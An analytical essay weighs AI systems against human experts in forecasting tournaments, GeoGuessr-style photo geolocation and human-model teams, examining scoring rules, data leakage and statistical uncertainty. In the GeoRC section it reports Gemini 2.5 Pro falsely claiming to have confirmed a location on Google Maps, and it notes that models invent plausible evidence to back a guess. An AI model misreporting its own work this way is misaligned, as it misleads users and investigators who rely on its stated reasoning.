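Metaculus compares teams of bots with its Pro Forecasters, whom it selects for their records on the site. Both teams answer the same new questions, so the comparison needs no extrapolation. In early 2026, ten Pros and the bots answered the same 99 scored questions about events due by May. The Pros had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots answered in the last hour and a half and could not see the Pros' forecasts.

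Metaculus chose the ten bots by their scores on separate questions, so luck on the shared ones could not help a bot get into the team. It then pooled each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions. When the answer is yes, the bots' score is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

If the bots say 60% and the Pros 70%, the bots score 100 × ln(0.6/0.7) = −15.4. Zero means a tie. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* and Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, give these averages:

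| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 (implied by p = 0.935) |

The Pros led in all six seasons, and their lead was statistically significant in three of the first four. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, while −1.25 means about 1% less, so the gap has become very small. The summer result is slightly closer to zero than the spring one but less precise, so it does not show that the bots improved between the two.

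In spring, the Pros scored better than the bots on 64% of the questions. If the teams were equally likely to win each question, a split that uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. But many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, which nearly cancelled out the Pros' more frequent wins in the average. With 99 questions, a few large errors can decide the average, so the next seasons could easily favour either side.

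In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake the site's wider community by April and the Pros by mid-2027. By May, models were close to the community on its standard test but still well behind the Pros. The projection is for single models with a fixed prompt, so a team of specialised agents nearly matching the Pros does not refute it. But the result shows that a forecast about "AI" can depend heavily on whether it includes the programs that developers build around the models.

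### The Metaculus Cup

AI systems have won more clearly in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament open to anyone. In summer 2025, a simple bot run by Metaculus finished 37th out of 551. In spring 2026, people took the top two places and an agent from the company Preseen came third. That July, forecasters on Metaculus gave a bot only a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup. The Hindustan Times article reports that AI systems then finished first, second and fifth.

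Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning bot, spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, and beat four start-ups that had together raised more than $15 million. A winning bot evidently doesn't require expensive data or a large engineering team.

The Cup is weaker evidence than the comparison with the Pros. It has only about fifty questions, and the best forecasters do not necessarily enter. Luck also plays a large part. Only two of the ten best people in the spring Cup were in the top ten partway through the summer Cup, and one of Preseen's agents had fallen to 40th. The scoring also rewards forecasters who are close to the right answer for longest. An agent can easily update every forecast daily, while a person with a job may not. That persistence is a real advantage in practice, but it does not necessarily show better judgement.

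Wilson reports that four of the ten Pros outscored every individual bot on the summer questions that the Pros also answered. Nine had done so in the spring. The best individual people therefore still had a slight lead over the best individual bots, even though a bot won the Cup that summer.

de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, describes a change of mind. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions, and now considers them close. De Neufville works with Preseen, so this opinion also comes from someone with an interest in the outcome.

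### Superforecasters from 2024

Good Judgment's main objection to the ForecastBench result is that AI systems keep improving while the human score stays fixed. The superforecasters answered once, in July 2024, working largely alone and with little opportunity to update. The company says superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their forecasts, and that research has found teams more accurate than individuals. The objection is fair against the claim that AI matches superforecasters at their best. It matters less for the narrower claim that AI matches the median forecast of 39 people working separately, since taking the median already gives some of the benefit of a team.

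The comparison also rests on few human answers to market questions. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) recalculated the scores in August. On the 57 market questions that had resolved, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003. Subtracting the market's score from theirs gives an adjusted score of −0.0173. Cassi's adjusted score was −0.0220, on later questions. The two adjusted scores differ by 0.0047, and their confidence intervals imply a standard error of about 0.012 for that difference, so Cassi's higher rank on market questions could easily be due to chance.

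Dominus found that the market is easier to beat on some sets of questions than on others, so subtracting the market's error does not make scores on different sets fully comparable. Forecasters do best relative to the market when the price is near 50%, and half of all market questions have a price within 5 points of 0% or 100%. A set with more uncertain questions could therefore make forecasters look better than they are. Dominus estimated that this changed the superforecasters' score by only 0.0006, because their questions happened to have a mix that nearly cancelled out the effect.

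The published Brier Index is also a poor guide to change over time. For market questions, it is

index = 100 × [1 − √(adjusted score + average difficulty of all market questions)]

The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts and adjusted score had not changed. The average question difficulty had risen, which lowered everyone's index. Cassi's August index of 76.6 should therefore be compared with the superforecasters' 75.6 from the same day, not with their 80.3 from April.

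The Metaculus comparison is the best reply to the objection about old human scores, because it used fresh human forecasts, let the Pros discuss and update them, and still found a gap close to zero. Good Judgment's July article cited Metaculus as evidence that people led by a large margin. That was true of the results then available, but Metaculus published the much closer spring results in September. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026 but does not seem to have published any results from it by early December.

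### Copying the market

ForecastBench gives forecasters in its main rankings the market price from ten days before their answers are due. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 nearly copied these prices, submitting the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. Markets are usually accurate, so a model can earn a good score this way without forecasting anything.

Dominus calculated that a forecaster who always submitted the price it was shown would have an index of 70.9 on market questions, and one who knew in advance what the price would be on the due date would have 72.3. Cassi's 76.6 and the superforecasters' 75.6 are higher than both, so copying alone cannot explain either score. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 scored significantly worse than the price they were shown. The institute's own simple models typically scored 68.1 with the price in the prompt and 51.5 without it, and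 the lower score is barely better than always answering 50%.

Cassi's lead over the market may be luck. Among 527 entries, a few will beat the market by chance, and none passed a test that allowed for this. Dominus argues that Cassi and the superforecasters should each be tested separately because other people had singled them out beforehand, and each then beats the market price at the usual 5% significance level. This argument is convincing for the superforecasters, who were the human baseline from the start, but less so for Cassi, which the institute had singled out because of its high score on many of the same questions.

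The superforecasters also saw market prices, so the prices gave the AI systems no special advantage. Some superforecasters used them openly, and one wrote that the current price of 36% seemed about right. The comparison therefore measures how well people and machines improve on a price, but not how well they would forecast without one. Copying a price is fine for someone who wants the best available probability, but many practical questions have no market.

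Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system predicted US interest-rate decisions about as well as the market did. According to the system's explanations, it relied on market prices. Good Judgment says that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Relying on market prices is a real weakness, since a forecaster that follows the market will repeat its mistakes. But the US Federal Reserve makes only eight scheduled rate decisions a year, markets follow them closely, and the claim about superforecasters comes from the company that sells their forecasts.

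Trading profits, however, suggest that some agents can find prices that are wrong, because an agent that only copied the market price could not make money. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, according to the Hindustan Times article. FutureSearch's $100,000 portfolio there gained 6% between June and September. But these profits may reflect speed more than judgement, since an agent can check hundreds of small markets for mistakes that no skilled person has had time to correct. Traders who lost money with similar systems are also less likely to publicise their results.

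### One system against a crowd

A reader of the post by Bastani and colleagues objected that the test was unfair to the models because a single model had to beat the pooled forecast of 39 people. The reader suggested comparing one model with one superforecaster, or a group of models with a group of people.

This was a good objection to the October 2025 result, but it hardly applies to Cassi's system, which already combines several models. Metaculus compares both single bots and teams of bots with the Pro team. In spring 2026, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, so pooling closed about half of the gap. Larger teams did worse because they included weaker bots, and taking the median does not correct for weak bots when they are the majority. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

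AI developers can enter many systems, an advantage the superforecasters lacked. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, a survey respondent notes that with enough attempts, one will eventually beat the human score by chance. Metaculus reduces this problem by choosing its bot team on separate questions, and its similar result makes it unlikely that the ForecastBench result is mainly luck.

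### Tests on past events

Several researchers had claimed well before these results that their AI systems matched the best human forecasters, but they had mostly tested the systems on events that had already happened. Metaculus reviewed these claims in May 2026 and did not accept them as conclusive.

A system by Phan and colleagues had a Brier score of 0.0934 on 177 past questions, against 0.0952 for a human crowd (lower is better). Before Platt scaling, which adjusts the predicted probabilities, the system's score was 0.0999. The researchers did not apply the same correction to the crowd's forecasts, so the comparison was uneven. The system may also have seen information published after the forecast date, because its searches could return articles with wrong dates. Another researcher, Danny Halawi, informally tested the system on different questions and did not get the same result.

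The *AIA Forecaster* report made a more careful claim. Its system scored 0.108 on two past rounds of ForecastBench, slightly better than the superforecasters' 0.111, but its developers found leaked information in 1.65% of search results. Leaks that rare could still account for the lead, which is only 0.003. If a leak improves the score on a question by 0.10, leaks on 3% of the questions would produce the whole lead. An agent reads many search results for each question, so the share of questions with a leak could be higher than 1.65%. The developers also ran a live test on 64 markets, which was too few to distinguish their system from the market.

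Telling a model to ignore outcomes it already knows does not solve the problem. Metaculus cites *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, which found a 52% gap in Brier scores when researchers asked models to pretend not to know the outcomes. A person who has heard an election result would have similar trouble estimating what they would have predicted beforehand.

Past events are still useful for developing forecasting agents. Developers can run the same agent on the same questions many times, changing one part to see whether the forecasts improve. They can't do this with a human forecaster who remembers the answers. If leakage helps both versions of the agent equally, comparing them may still be useful. But a change that makes the agent better at finding leaked answers would also look like an improvement, so the final test has to be on future events.

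### Longer forecasts and the limits of prediction

The evidence for parity comes mostly from questions that resolve within months. Governments and companies often need forecasts over several years, and few AI forecasts were made that long ago. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI start-up Mantic, thinks human judgement still has an advantage over such periods, according to the Hindustan Times article. ForecastBench also uses only yes-or-no questions, while many decisions depend on how large something will be. The Metaculus questions include numerical ones, on which the bots narrowly beat the Pros in spring 2026, but there were fewer than 30 of them. Experts still consider AI worse than top superforecasters on conditional questions, such as what would happen to the stock market if a certain party won, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026).

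AI may also have less room to overtake people at forecasting than at chess. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* quotes Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who argue that much forecasting error comes from chance events and that trained people are already near the limit of accuracy. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections.

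Parity fits this prediction, but it also fits a steady rise that happens to be passing the human level in 2026. Within a year or two, the bots' scores against the Pros would become clearly positive if the rise continued, but would stay near zero if the prediction were right. Even a lasting tie would be ambiguous, because the Pros can use AI for their own research, so their forecasts may improve along with the bots' even if people working alone have fallen behind.

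## Can language models beat experts at geographic judgment?

Language models that can read images now come close to the best human experts at judging where a photograph was taken. Testers can score these guesses immediately by measuring how far off they are, whereas they have to wait for events to score a forecast. The recognised experts compete for large prizes at an online game called GeoGuessr. Championship players beat the models in the two main comparisons, though neither comparison covers the newest models.

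### The game and its scoring

GeoGuessr shows players a scene from Google Street View and asks them to mark the spot on a world map. In some versions they can travel along the road, while in the strictest they get a single fixed frame. Radu Casapu, the 2025 world champion, starts with clues that identify a country, such as roads and electricity poles, then turns to vegetation and architecture. In one example from Georgia Tech (2026), a red roof and white walls suggested Spain or Portugal, and trees like eucalyptus narrowed this to northern Portugal or Galicia, in north-western Spain. The signposts were flat and wide, which is common in Spain but not in Portugal, so Casapu correctly chose Galicia.

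Other clues come from how Google collected the pictures. The software developer Willison (2025) passes on several that players use. Street View's camera generations differ in sharpness, and most countries have pictures from only one or two. In Nigeria and Tunisia, a second car follows the camera car. In Senegal, Montenegro and Albania, the software that joins the pictures left large rifts in the sky. These clues help players win games but are useless for locating a holiday photo, so a championship partly measures knowledge of Street View.

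GeoGuessr does not publish its scoring rule, but players and researchers have estimated it. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoGuesser Bench*, use this version for the world map:

S = 5000 × exp(−10d / 14,917)

Here d is the distance in kilometres between the guess and the true location, and 14,917 km is the diagonal of the rectangle that encloses the map. A guess 70 km off gives an exponent of −700/14,917 = −0.047 and a score of about 4,770. A guess 207 km off gives an exponent of −0.139 and a score of about 4,352. The score halves with every 1,034 km of error.

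Winning a match also requires managing risk. In the deciding game of the 2026 world final, according to 444.hu's *Magyar győzelem a Geoguessr-világbajnokságon* (2026), Szabolcs Debre faced a dirt road between a swamp and a fishing pond, with almost no clue to where in the former Soviet region it was. Belarus is not in the game, but Debre clicked on the middle of it because it lies between Ukraine and the Baltic states. The opponent guessed further away, and Debre went on to win the title. Guessing in between can lower a player's average score. If a scene is equally likely to be in either of two places 1,000 km apart, choosing one of them scores 5,000 or about 2,558, an average of 3,779, while the midpoint always scores 3,576. A player in a final may accept the lower average to avoid a very low score, but most tests of models count only the average.

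### From PIGEON to o3

The first system to beat a GeoGuessr professional reliably was a specialised image model, not a language model. Haas, Skreta and colleagues (2023) built the model, PIGEON, from CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million captioned pictures. They trained it further on 100,000 Street View locations from the game, with four pictures of each. PIGEON divides the world into cells that mostly follow administrative boundaries. It picks the five most likely cells, compares the new scene with training scenes from each, and returns the coordinates of the match it rates most likely.

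Ordinary training on cells would treat a guess in the next district as no better than one on another continent. Haas and colleagues therefore gave partial credit for near misses:

credit = exp(−extra distance / 75)

The extra distance is the distance from the true location to the guessed cell's centre, minus the distance from the true location to the correct cell's centre. A guess with an extra distance of 75 km gets a credit of 0.37, and one with an extra distance of 750 km gets almost none.

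On 5,000 new locations, PIGEON named the right country 92% of the time and had a median error of 44 km. Haas and colleagues then entered it in 458 matches against people who did not know they were playing a machine. It was more accurate than players in the Champion Division, the top 0.01%. It also won all six games against one of the world's leading professionals. An evenly matched player would have a 1.6% chance of doing that, so the result is probably not luck, though it comes from a single opponent.

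PIGEON could do little except locate pictures. More surprisingly, general-purpose language models became good at GeoGuessr without special training for it. In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 played five rounds against Sam Patterson, a player ranked just below the Champion Division. o3 won by 23,179 to 22,054, according to HackSignal's *AI Triumphs Over GeoGuessr Master in Landmark Visual Analysis Challenge*. Slashdot's *OpenAI's o3 Model Beats Master-Level Geoguessr Player* reports that the model named all five countries and twice guessed within a few hundred metres of the correct location.

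Five rounds are too few to rank two players. Patterson's guess was closer in three of them, as Willison points out in *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player*, but o3 won on points because it won its two rounds by larger margins. It finished 1,125 points ahead, about what a player loses by missing one location by 380 km. The match does show that o3 could play at roughly Patterson's level on a good day. Patterson also ruled out one kind of leakage by putting false GPS coordinates in the picture files. In one case o3 noticed that the coordinates pointed to Bangkok while the scene looked Andean.

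Readers who tried o3 on their own photos had mixed results. One, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr*, tested five pictures. The model located one exactly, identified the right country for another, placed two in the wrong part of the Mediterranean and put the last on the wrong continent.

### Right answers, weaker reasons

Talreja, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *GeoRC*, compared models with three players from the Champion Division, including Casapu. The players, who are also co-authors of the study, located Street View scenes and wrote down the evidence for each answer. These are the shares of countries they and some of the models got right:

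| Who or what answered | Countries right | Agreement with experts' reasons (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Casapu | 97.3% | 56.7 (average of the three experts) |
| Second expert | 96.7% | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.2% | 43.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.4% | 40.2 |
| Third expert | 90.0% | |
| GPT-5 | 88.4% | 42.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 77.8% | 43.7 |
| Llama 3.2 (11 billion parameters) | 58.4% | 24.0 |

According to the abstract, the models' accuracy "rivals the best human experts". That is generous, because the best model made more than three times as many errors per scene as Casapu did. The claim would be fair for a Champion-level player, since two of the best models narrowly beat the third expert. The body of the paper matches the table more closely, concluding that "humans still reign supreme" by a small margin that probably depends on the set-up.

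The experts' percentages are based on the 150 scenes that all three located, while the models' are based on all 500. A 6-point gap is too large to blame on chance with this many scenes, but easier scenes could account for part of it. The experts also had a compass, which they sometimes used to work out the hemisphere, and the models did not.

The gap between experts and models was larger for explanations. A language model judged each explanation by comparing its points with those an expert had made about the same scene. The F1 score combines how well the expert's explanation supports those points with how fully they cover the expert's. Experts scored only 56.7 when compared with one another, because a scene usually contains more clues than anyone needs. GPT-4.1 scored highest among the models, at 43.7. A language model given the location but not the picture scored 18.1 by inventing plausible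 evidence, so GPT-4.1 was about two-thirds of the way from that baseline to the experts' score.

A model could get a low F1 score by using valid clues that the expert left out, but many of the models' reasons were plainly bad. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a roadside post as a design used in Germany when the picture came from Czechia. It correctly placed another picture in Ukraine but claimed to have confirmed the village on Google Maps, which it could not open. Models also overlooked small details that experts used, such as distant snow poles and faint lines at the edge of a road.

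James Hays, one of the researchers, suspects that the models recognise a place first and then look for evidence to support the answer. That would explain why the details they invent so often agree with a correct guess. People may do this too, but Casapu at least cited things that were in the picture. This matters to an investigator who has to check an answer before publishing it.

### Championship rounds

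GeoGuesser Bench allows a more direct comparison with top players. Mao and colleagues tested 23 models on 42 rounds from the grand finals of the 2023 and 2024 world championships. Each model worked as an agent that could turn the camera, zoom and move along the street. The human score for each round is the better of the two finalists' scores.

The finalists averaged 4,770 points and the best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 4,352. These averages correspond to errors of 70 km and 207 km, but neither distance describes a typical guess. Opus 4.8's median score was 4,923, an error of about 23 km. A few very bad rounds, including two in which it gave no answer, lowered its average. The 418-point gap between the two averages is more than three times the agent's standard error of 128, so it probably isn't due to the choice of rounds.

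Using the better finalist's score in each round makes the human average higher than either player's own. Suppose two finalists each score 5,000 in half the rounds and 4,500 in the other half, independently of each other. Each averages 4,750, but the better score in each round averages 4,875. A single finalist would therefore have been easier to beat than the published figure implies. Conditions also differed, and it is hard to tell which side the differences favored overall. The players had one minute per round and could place their guess on a map. The agents had up to 40 steps and no such time limit, but had to state the coordinates from memory.

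#### Rounds without an answer

Across all the models, 46% of the championship rounds scored zero, mostly because the agent declined to answer or used up its steps without answering. The instructions allowed "I do not know" as a reply. They also explained the scoring, under which any guess at all earns more than zero, so declining was always a mistake. This produces large differences between a model's overall average and its average on the rounds it answered:

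| Model | Average, all 42 rounds | Rounds scoring zero | Average on the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4,352 | 2 | 4,570 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4,306 | 4 | 4,760 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,821 | 18 | 4,937 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 594 | 37 | 4,987 |
| GPT-5.2 | 524 | 37 | 4,401 |

Mao and colleagues warn against concluding from the last column that Claude Fable 5 is better than the finalists, because each model answered a different selection of rounds and may have answered the easy ones. To match the finalists over all 42 rounds, Fable 5 would have needed an average of about 4,548 on the 18 it missed, which means errors of around 141 km. That seems possible for a model this accurate, especially since none of its zeros came from declining to answer and most came from running out of steps. A comparison with the finalists' scores on the same 24 rounds would be more informative.

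Mao and colleagues also tried removing the agents' ability to move, which saved steps and helped most of the 13 models they tested this way. Opus 4.8 rose to 4,646, 124 points behind the finalists, a gap that could easily be due to luck over 42 rounds. This was one of several variations, and choosing the best one afterwards slightly inflates the model's score. Still, much of the human lead in the main test seems to come from how the agents used their steps, and less from knowledge of what places look like.

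#### Could the models have remembered the rounds?

Broadcasts of the finals were public, so the locations might have been in the models' training data. Mao and colleagues checked this with 80 new locations they chose themselves. A model that had memorised the finals should have done unusually well on them compared with the new locations. But 19 of the 23 models did better on the new ones, and the models ranked almost identically on the two sets, with a correlation of 0.97. This makes it unlikely that memorisation gave particular models a large advantage. It is weaker evidence against a small advantage shared by all of them, because the new locations may be easier than those in the finals.

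The benchmark also includes tasks that depend more on exploring a scene. Agents named the street, city, region or country correctly in at most 62.5% of cases, and found, read or counted nearby objects in at most 35%. GPT-5.4 came third of 23 at locating the new scenes but tied for 18th at finding objects. No people attempted these tasks, so we don't know how an expert would compare, although counting the lanterns along a street doesn't seem to require expertise.

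### Claims that models have overtaken experts

In some reports, language models already beat experts. TBPN Digest's *Gemini 3 beats humans at GeoGuessr and trained entirely on Google TPUs* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored more points than professionals but was worse at naming countries. Both results are possible because a guess 20 km from the right spot but across a border still scores about 4,933 points. However, the article doesn't give the scores or identify the opponents or the test.

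One possible basis for the claim is GeoBench, a public ranking that records both points and countries. Epoch AI's *GeoBench* says that some of the more expensive models located as few as 20 pictures from its main map, and it describes no human baseline. Talreja and colleagues' figures put Gemini 3 Pro 7 points behind Casapu on countries, which supports that part of the claim, but they do not include distances or points scored. There is therefore little evidence that the model beat professionals.

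Other claims use a human score taken from PIGEON's matches, in which Champion players had a median error of 151 km. *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models* (Jay, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) concluded that an agent could surpass experts because its median error fell below the Champions' after three views of a scene. But the agent's pictures came from within about 10 km of a city, where signs and buildings are common, while GeoGuessr players also see empty country roads. The study's own human baseline was eight volunteers with little or no experience of the game, whose median error was 3,737 km.

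Those volunteers' errors had a correlation of only about 0.2 with GPT-4o's, so the pictures that were hard for people were mostly different from those that were hard for the model. Luo and colleagues found a similarly weak relation between models and neuroscientists on BrainBench.

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) makes the most serious claim for newer models. The company had its models locate 6,000 Flickr photos without search or other tools. The median error was 37 km for Claude Mythos Preview and 47 km for Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic compared these with the same 151 km and judged that language models were "approaching superhuman capabilities for geolocating outdoor photos". Results were similar for photos from after the models' training cutoff, so memory of the particular pictures is unlikely to explain them.

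The comparison with the Champions is much less secure, and its faults point in both directions:

- The human figure probably overstates the players' usual error, because rounds in those matches became harder as a match went on. PIGEON itself missed by more in the matches than it did on ordinary locations.
- Flickr users photograph the same popular places again and again. In four older sets of test photos, Haas and colleagues found that between 58% and 77% of the locations were within 100 metres of a picture in a standard training collection. A model may know a square in Rome from thousands of other photos, which is real knowledge but does not help on an unfamiliar road.
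- The players could look around, while the models saw one still picture. This is a large handicap. PIGEON's median error more than doubled, from 61 km to 131 km, when an early version of it received one view in place of four.

Error distances from different sets of photos are a poor way to compare skill. Anthropic's Opus 5 had a median error of 181 km on the Flickr photos, while the older Opus 4.8 was typically within about 23 km in the championship rounds, where it could look around. The newest models may well beat champions at locating ordinary photos. If their lead is as large as Anthropic's figures suggest, it would be easy to confirm by showing champions a few hundred of the same photos.

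In *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, Postma and Ramalho (2026) checked Anthropic's claim. They work for Bellingcat, an investigative organisation that often has to establish where a picture was taken. They gave models 52 photos that had never appeared online and asked for one set of coordinates for each. Claude Opus, Claude Fable and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best. The top models placed more than half of the photos within 25 km of the true location, but none came close to finding the exact spot every time.

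GeoGuessr's scoring makes this weakness hard to see. Improving a guess from 5 km to 500 metres gains only about 15 points, while going from 500 km to 50 km gains about 1,259. Postma and Ramalho therefore added a logarithmic score that treats both as the same tenfold improvement. Their scores compare models only with each other, so they don't establish whether an experienced investigator would have done better on the same photos. Speed is a clearer advantage, since the best models could narrow down some locations faster than a person could.

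The leading model also changes quickly. OpenAI's o4-mini-high won Bellingcat's test in June 2025, according to GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*, and Google's AI Mode had taken first place by August. Casapu told Georgia Tech that perhaps only a handful of players can still beat the best models, and that soon there may be none. This is one person's opinion, but Casapu has won the championship and competed against the models.

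### Geography from text alone

Language models can also make geographic estimates without a picture. GeoLLM, a 2023 project, gave models a place's coordinates, its address and a list of what was nearby, and trained them to estimate quantities such as population density. The researchers compared the results with those of other statistical methods, including some that use satellite images, but not with geographers' estimates. Models evidently learn a lot of geography from text, and researchers have even found rough maps of the world in their internal activity. But experts would normally look up population density in the census, so a model that estimates it well has not beaten them.

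Anthropic's recent test is closer to a task that people do professionally. The company gave models one week of posts by each of 1,697 anonymised Twitter users from a 2010 collection and asked where each user lived. The models could search the web, but a filter blocked searches for the posts. The median error was 20 km for Mythos Preview and 31 km for the weaker Sonnet 5, compared with 727 km for always guessing New York. To check whether the models had memorised the answers, Anthropic gave them only the pseudonyms of 185 users, and the models did no better than always guessing New York.

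A guess that is off by 20 km is usually still in the right metropolitan area, and making it often takes little inference. At least one model reliably placed 135 users within 1 km of home, and 95 of those users had mentioned a place such as a street, a venue or a university hall. Only 17 revealed their location through subtler clues such as dialect, local sports teams or transit lines. Anthropic attributes the other 23 mostly to luck.

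Anthropic reports no human score for this test either. A suitable comparison would be an expert investigator with the same posts, the same search tool and a realistic amount of time. The investigator would presumably catch the street names too, so the models could only be more accurate on the subtler cases. A sample of 17 users is too small to measure that advantage well.

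## Does adding a human expert improve a model's predictions?

People and models mostly had trouble with different items on BrainBench and in photo location. A team of a person and a model might therefore be more accurate than either alone, even when the model is clearly better than the person. Yáñez and colleagues found this result when they paired neuroscientists with fairly weak models, but a later study of crowdfunding projects did not. People who simply consult a model often end up less accurate than the model.

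### When a weaker judge can help

Suppose a model and an expert each say which of two abstracts is real, and their errors are independent. The best rule gives each answer a weight that depends on p, the judge's chance of being right, and picks the answer with the larger total:

weight = ln[p/(1 − p)]

This quantity is the log-odds, which is 0 for someone who is guessing. At the BrainBench averages, the model is right 81.4% of the time and has a weight of 1.48, while the expert is right 63.4% of the time and has a weight of 0.55. The model's weight is 0.93 larger, so the team always gives the same answer as the model alone. Three independent experts would all have to disagree with the model to overturn its answer.

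The expert still adds a little information. The model is right about 88% of the time when the expert agrees and 72% when the expert disagrees. Adjusting the model's probabilities to reflect this could improve its Brier score from 0.151 to 0.145. But the number of right answers only rises if the weights given to the model and the expert vary from case to case, so that a confident expert can overrule an unsure model.

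The expert's errors also have to differ from the model's. If both learned the same misleading rule, a confident expert only repeats the model's mistake, and adding the weights counts the same evidence twice. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that a weaker forecaster with unrelated errors can add more than a stronger but redundant one. The weaker forecaster can also be the machine, as in *AIA Forecaster*, where the system was less accurate than market prices but a combination of the two was more accurate than the prices alone.

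### Neuroscientists and models together

Yáñez and colleagues combined 503 expert judgements on the 100 BrainBench pairs written by GPT-4 with the choices of three Llama 2 chat models. They used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of evidence into a probability:

probability that the first abstract is real = 1/(1 + e^(−E)), where E = b₀ + b₁ × expert's confidence + b₂ × model's confidence

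The expert's confidence is the slider rating, and the model's is the difference in perplexity between the two versions of the abstract. Each is positive if that judge chose the first version and negative if it was the second. The regression fits b₀, b₁ and b₂ to past answers, and gives more weight to a judge whose confident answers tend to be right.

Suppose b₀ is 0, b₁ is 0.015 and b₂ is 20. An expert chooses the first abstract with a confidence of 90, which adds 1.35 to E. The model's perplexity is 0.03 lower for the second abstract, which subtracts 0.60. E is then 0.75, so the first abstract has a 68% chance of being real and the team follows the expert. If the perplexity difference had been 0.10, E would have been −0.65 and the team would have followed the model.

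The researchers tested the regression on pairs they hadn't used to fit it. They left out every judgement on one pair, fitted the weights to the other 99, and predicted the answer for the omitted pair, repeating this for all 100 pairs. The three models can form seven machine-only teams, and adding a human expert improved all seven.

Yáñez and colleagues plot the gains but don't state them as numbers, so a hypothetical example helps estimate their size. The experts were right 63.2% of the time when their confidence was in the lowest third of the scale, 66.5% in the middle third and 81.9% in the top third, which gives weights of 0.54, 0.69 and 1.51. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time on half the pairs and 67.8% on the other half, with weights of 2.94 and 0.74. An expert can then change the model's answer only when the expert is highly confident and the model is unsure. On the roughly 14%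 of pairs where that combination would occur, following the expert raises accuracy from 67.8% to 81.9%. Adding the expert would therefore raise overall accuracy by 2 points, from 81.4% to 83.4%.

The researchers also ignored confidence by setting every rating to 1. Adding an expert then no longer reliably helped, as the log-odds rule predicts. In a second task, recognising objects in very noisy images, adding a person helped whether or not the regression used confidence. That task had 16 possible answers, so the regression could perhaps learn that people recognise some kinds of object better than machines do, and others worse.

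The study's conditions made it easier for experts to help the models. The experts averaged about 70% on these pairs, and Yáñez and colleagues avoided the best models on BrainBench because a person would find little to correct in a far more accurate model's answers. Even the most confident of these experts could not improve the choices of a model whose least confident answers are right more than about 82% of the time. The study shows that a less accurate person can help a more accurate model, but it does not show that neuroscientists would help a current one.

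### Thirty crowdfunding projects

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) found no benefit from adding people. The study compared forecasts of which of 30 American technology projects would raise the most money on Kickstarter, a site where the public funds new products. All the projects had launched after the models' training cutoffs. The forecasts date from October 31 to November 2, 2025, when nearly all the campaigns were still open.

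GPT-5 wrote a summary of roughly 500 words for each of the 30 projects, leaving out the project's name and the money raised so far. Each of 19 models then compared every project with every other in both orders, for 870 comparisons per model. The researchers ranked the projects by how often each model picked them. The same task was split among 346 managers, who judged three pairs each. Three investors with MBA training each ranked all 30 projects on camera, without AI or search engines.

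The researchers then calculated how closely each ranking correlated with the order of the projects by money finally raised.

| Forecaster | Rank correlation with money raised |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.71 |
| Best investor | 0.45 |
| 346 managers | 0.19 |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and best investor combined | 0.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini combined | 0.77 |

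Gemini ordered 79% of pairs correctly, compared with 67% for the best investor. Adding the investor lowered Gemini's correlation, and no other pairing of a person with a model beat the model alone. Csaszar and colleagues warn of an "augmentation trap", in which a company adds human judgement to a better machine and gets worse decisions.

With only 30 projects, the drop from 0.74 to 0.67 could be luck. Even Gemini's much larger lead over the best investor had a p-value of 0.063. The researchers also identified the best model after seeing the results. The 19 models averaged only 0.51, and their ranking changed considerably in a second set of 26 projects, so a company could not easily have chosen the best one in advance.

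### Why the two studies disagree

The gap between the investors and the model can't be the whole explanation. In log-odds, the best investor's 67% is 0.71 and Gemini's 79% is 1.32, so the investor had over half of Gemini's weight. On the main BrainBench test, the average neuroscientist had little more than a third of the average model's weight.

The way Csaszar and colleagues combined the rankings also matters. They put each forecaster's scores on a common scale and added them with equal weight, so the investor counted as much as Gemini. For two forecasts whose correlations with the outcome are r₁ and r₂, and whose correlation with each other is r₁₂, the combined correlation is

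(r₁ + r₂)/√(2 + 2r₁₂)

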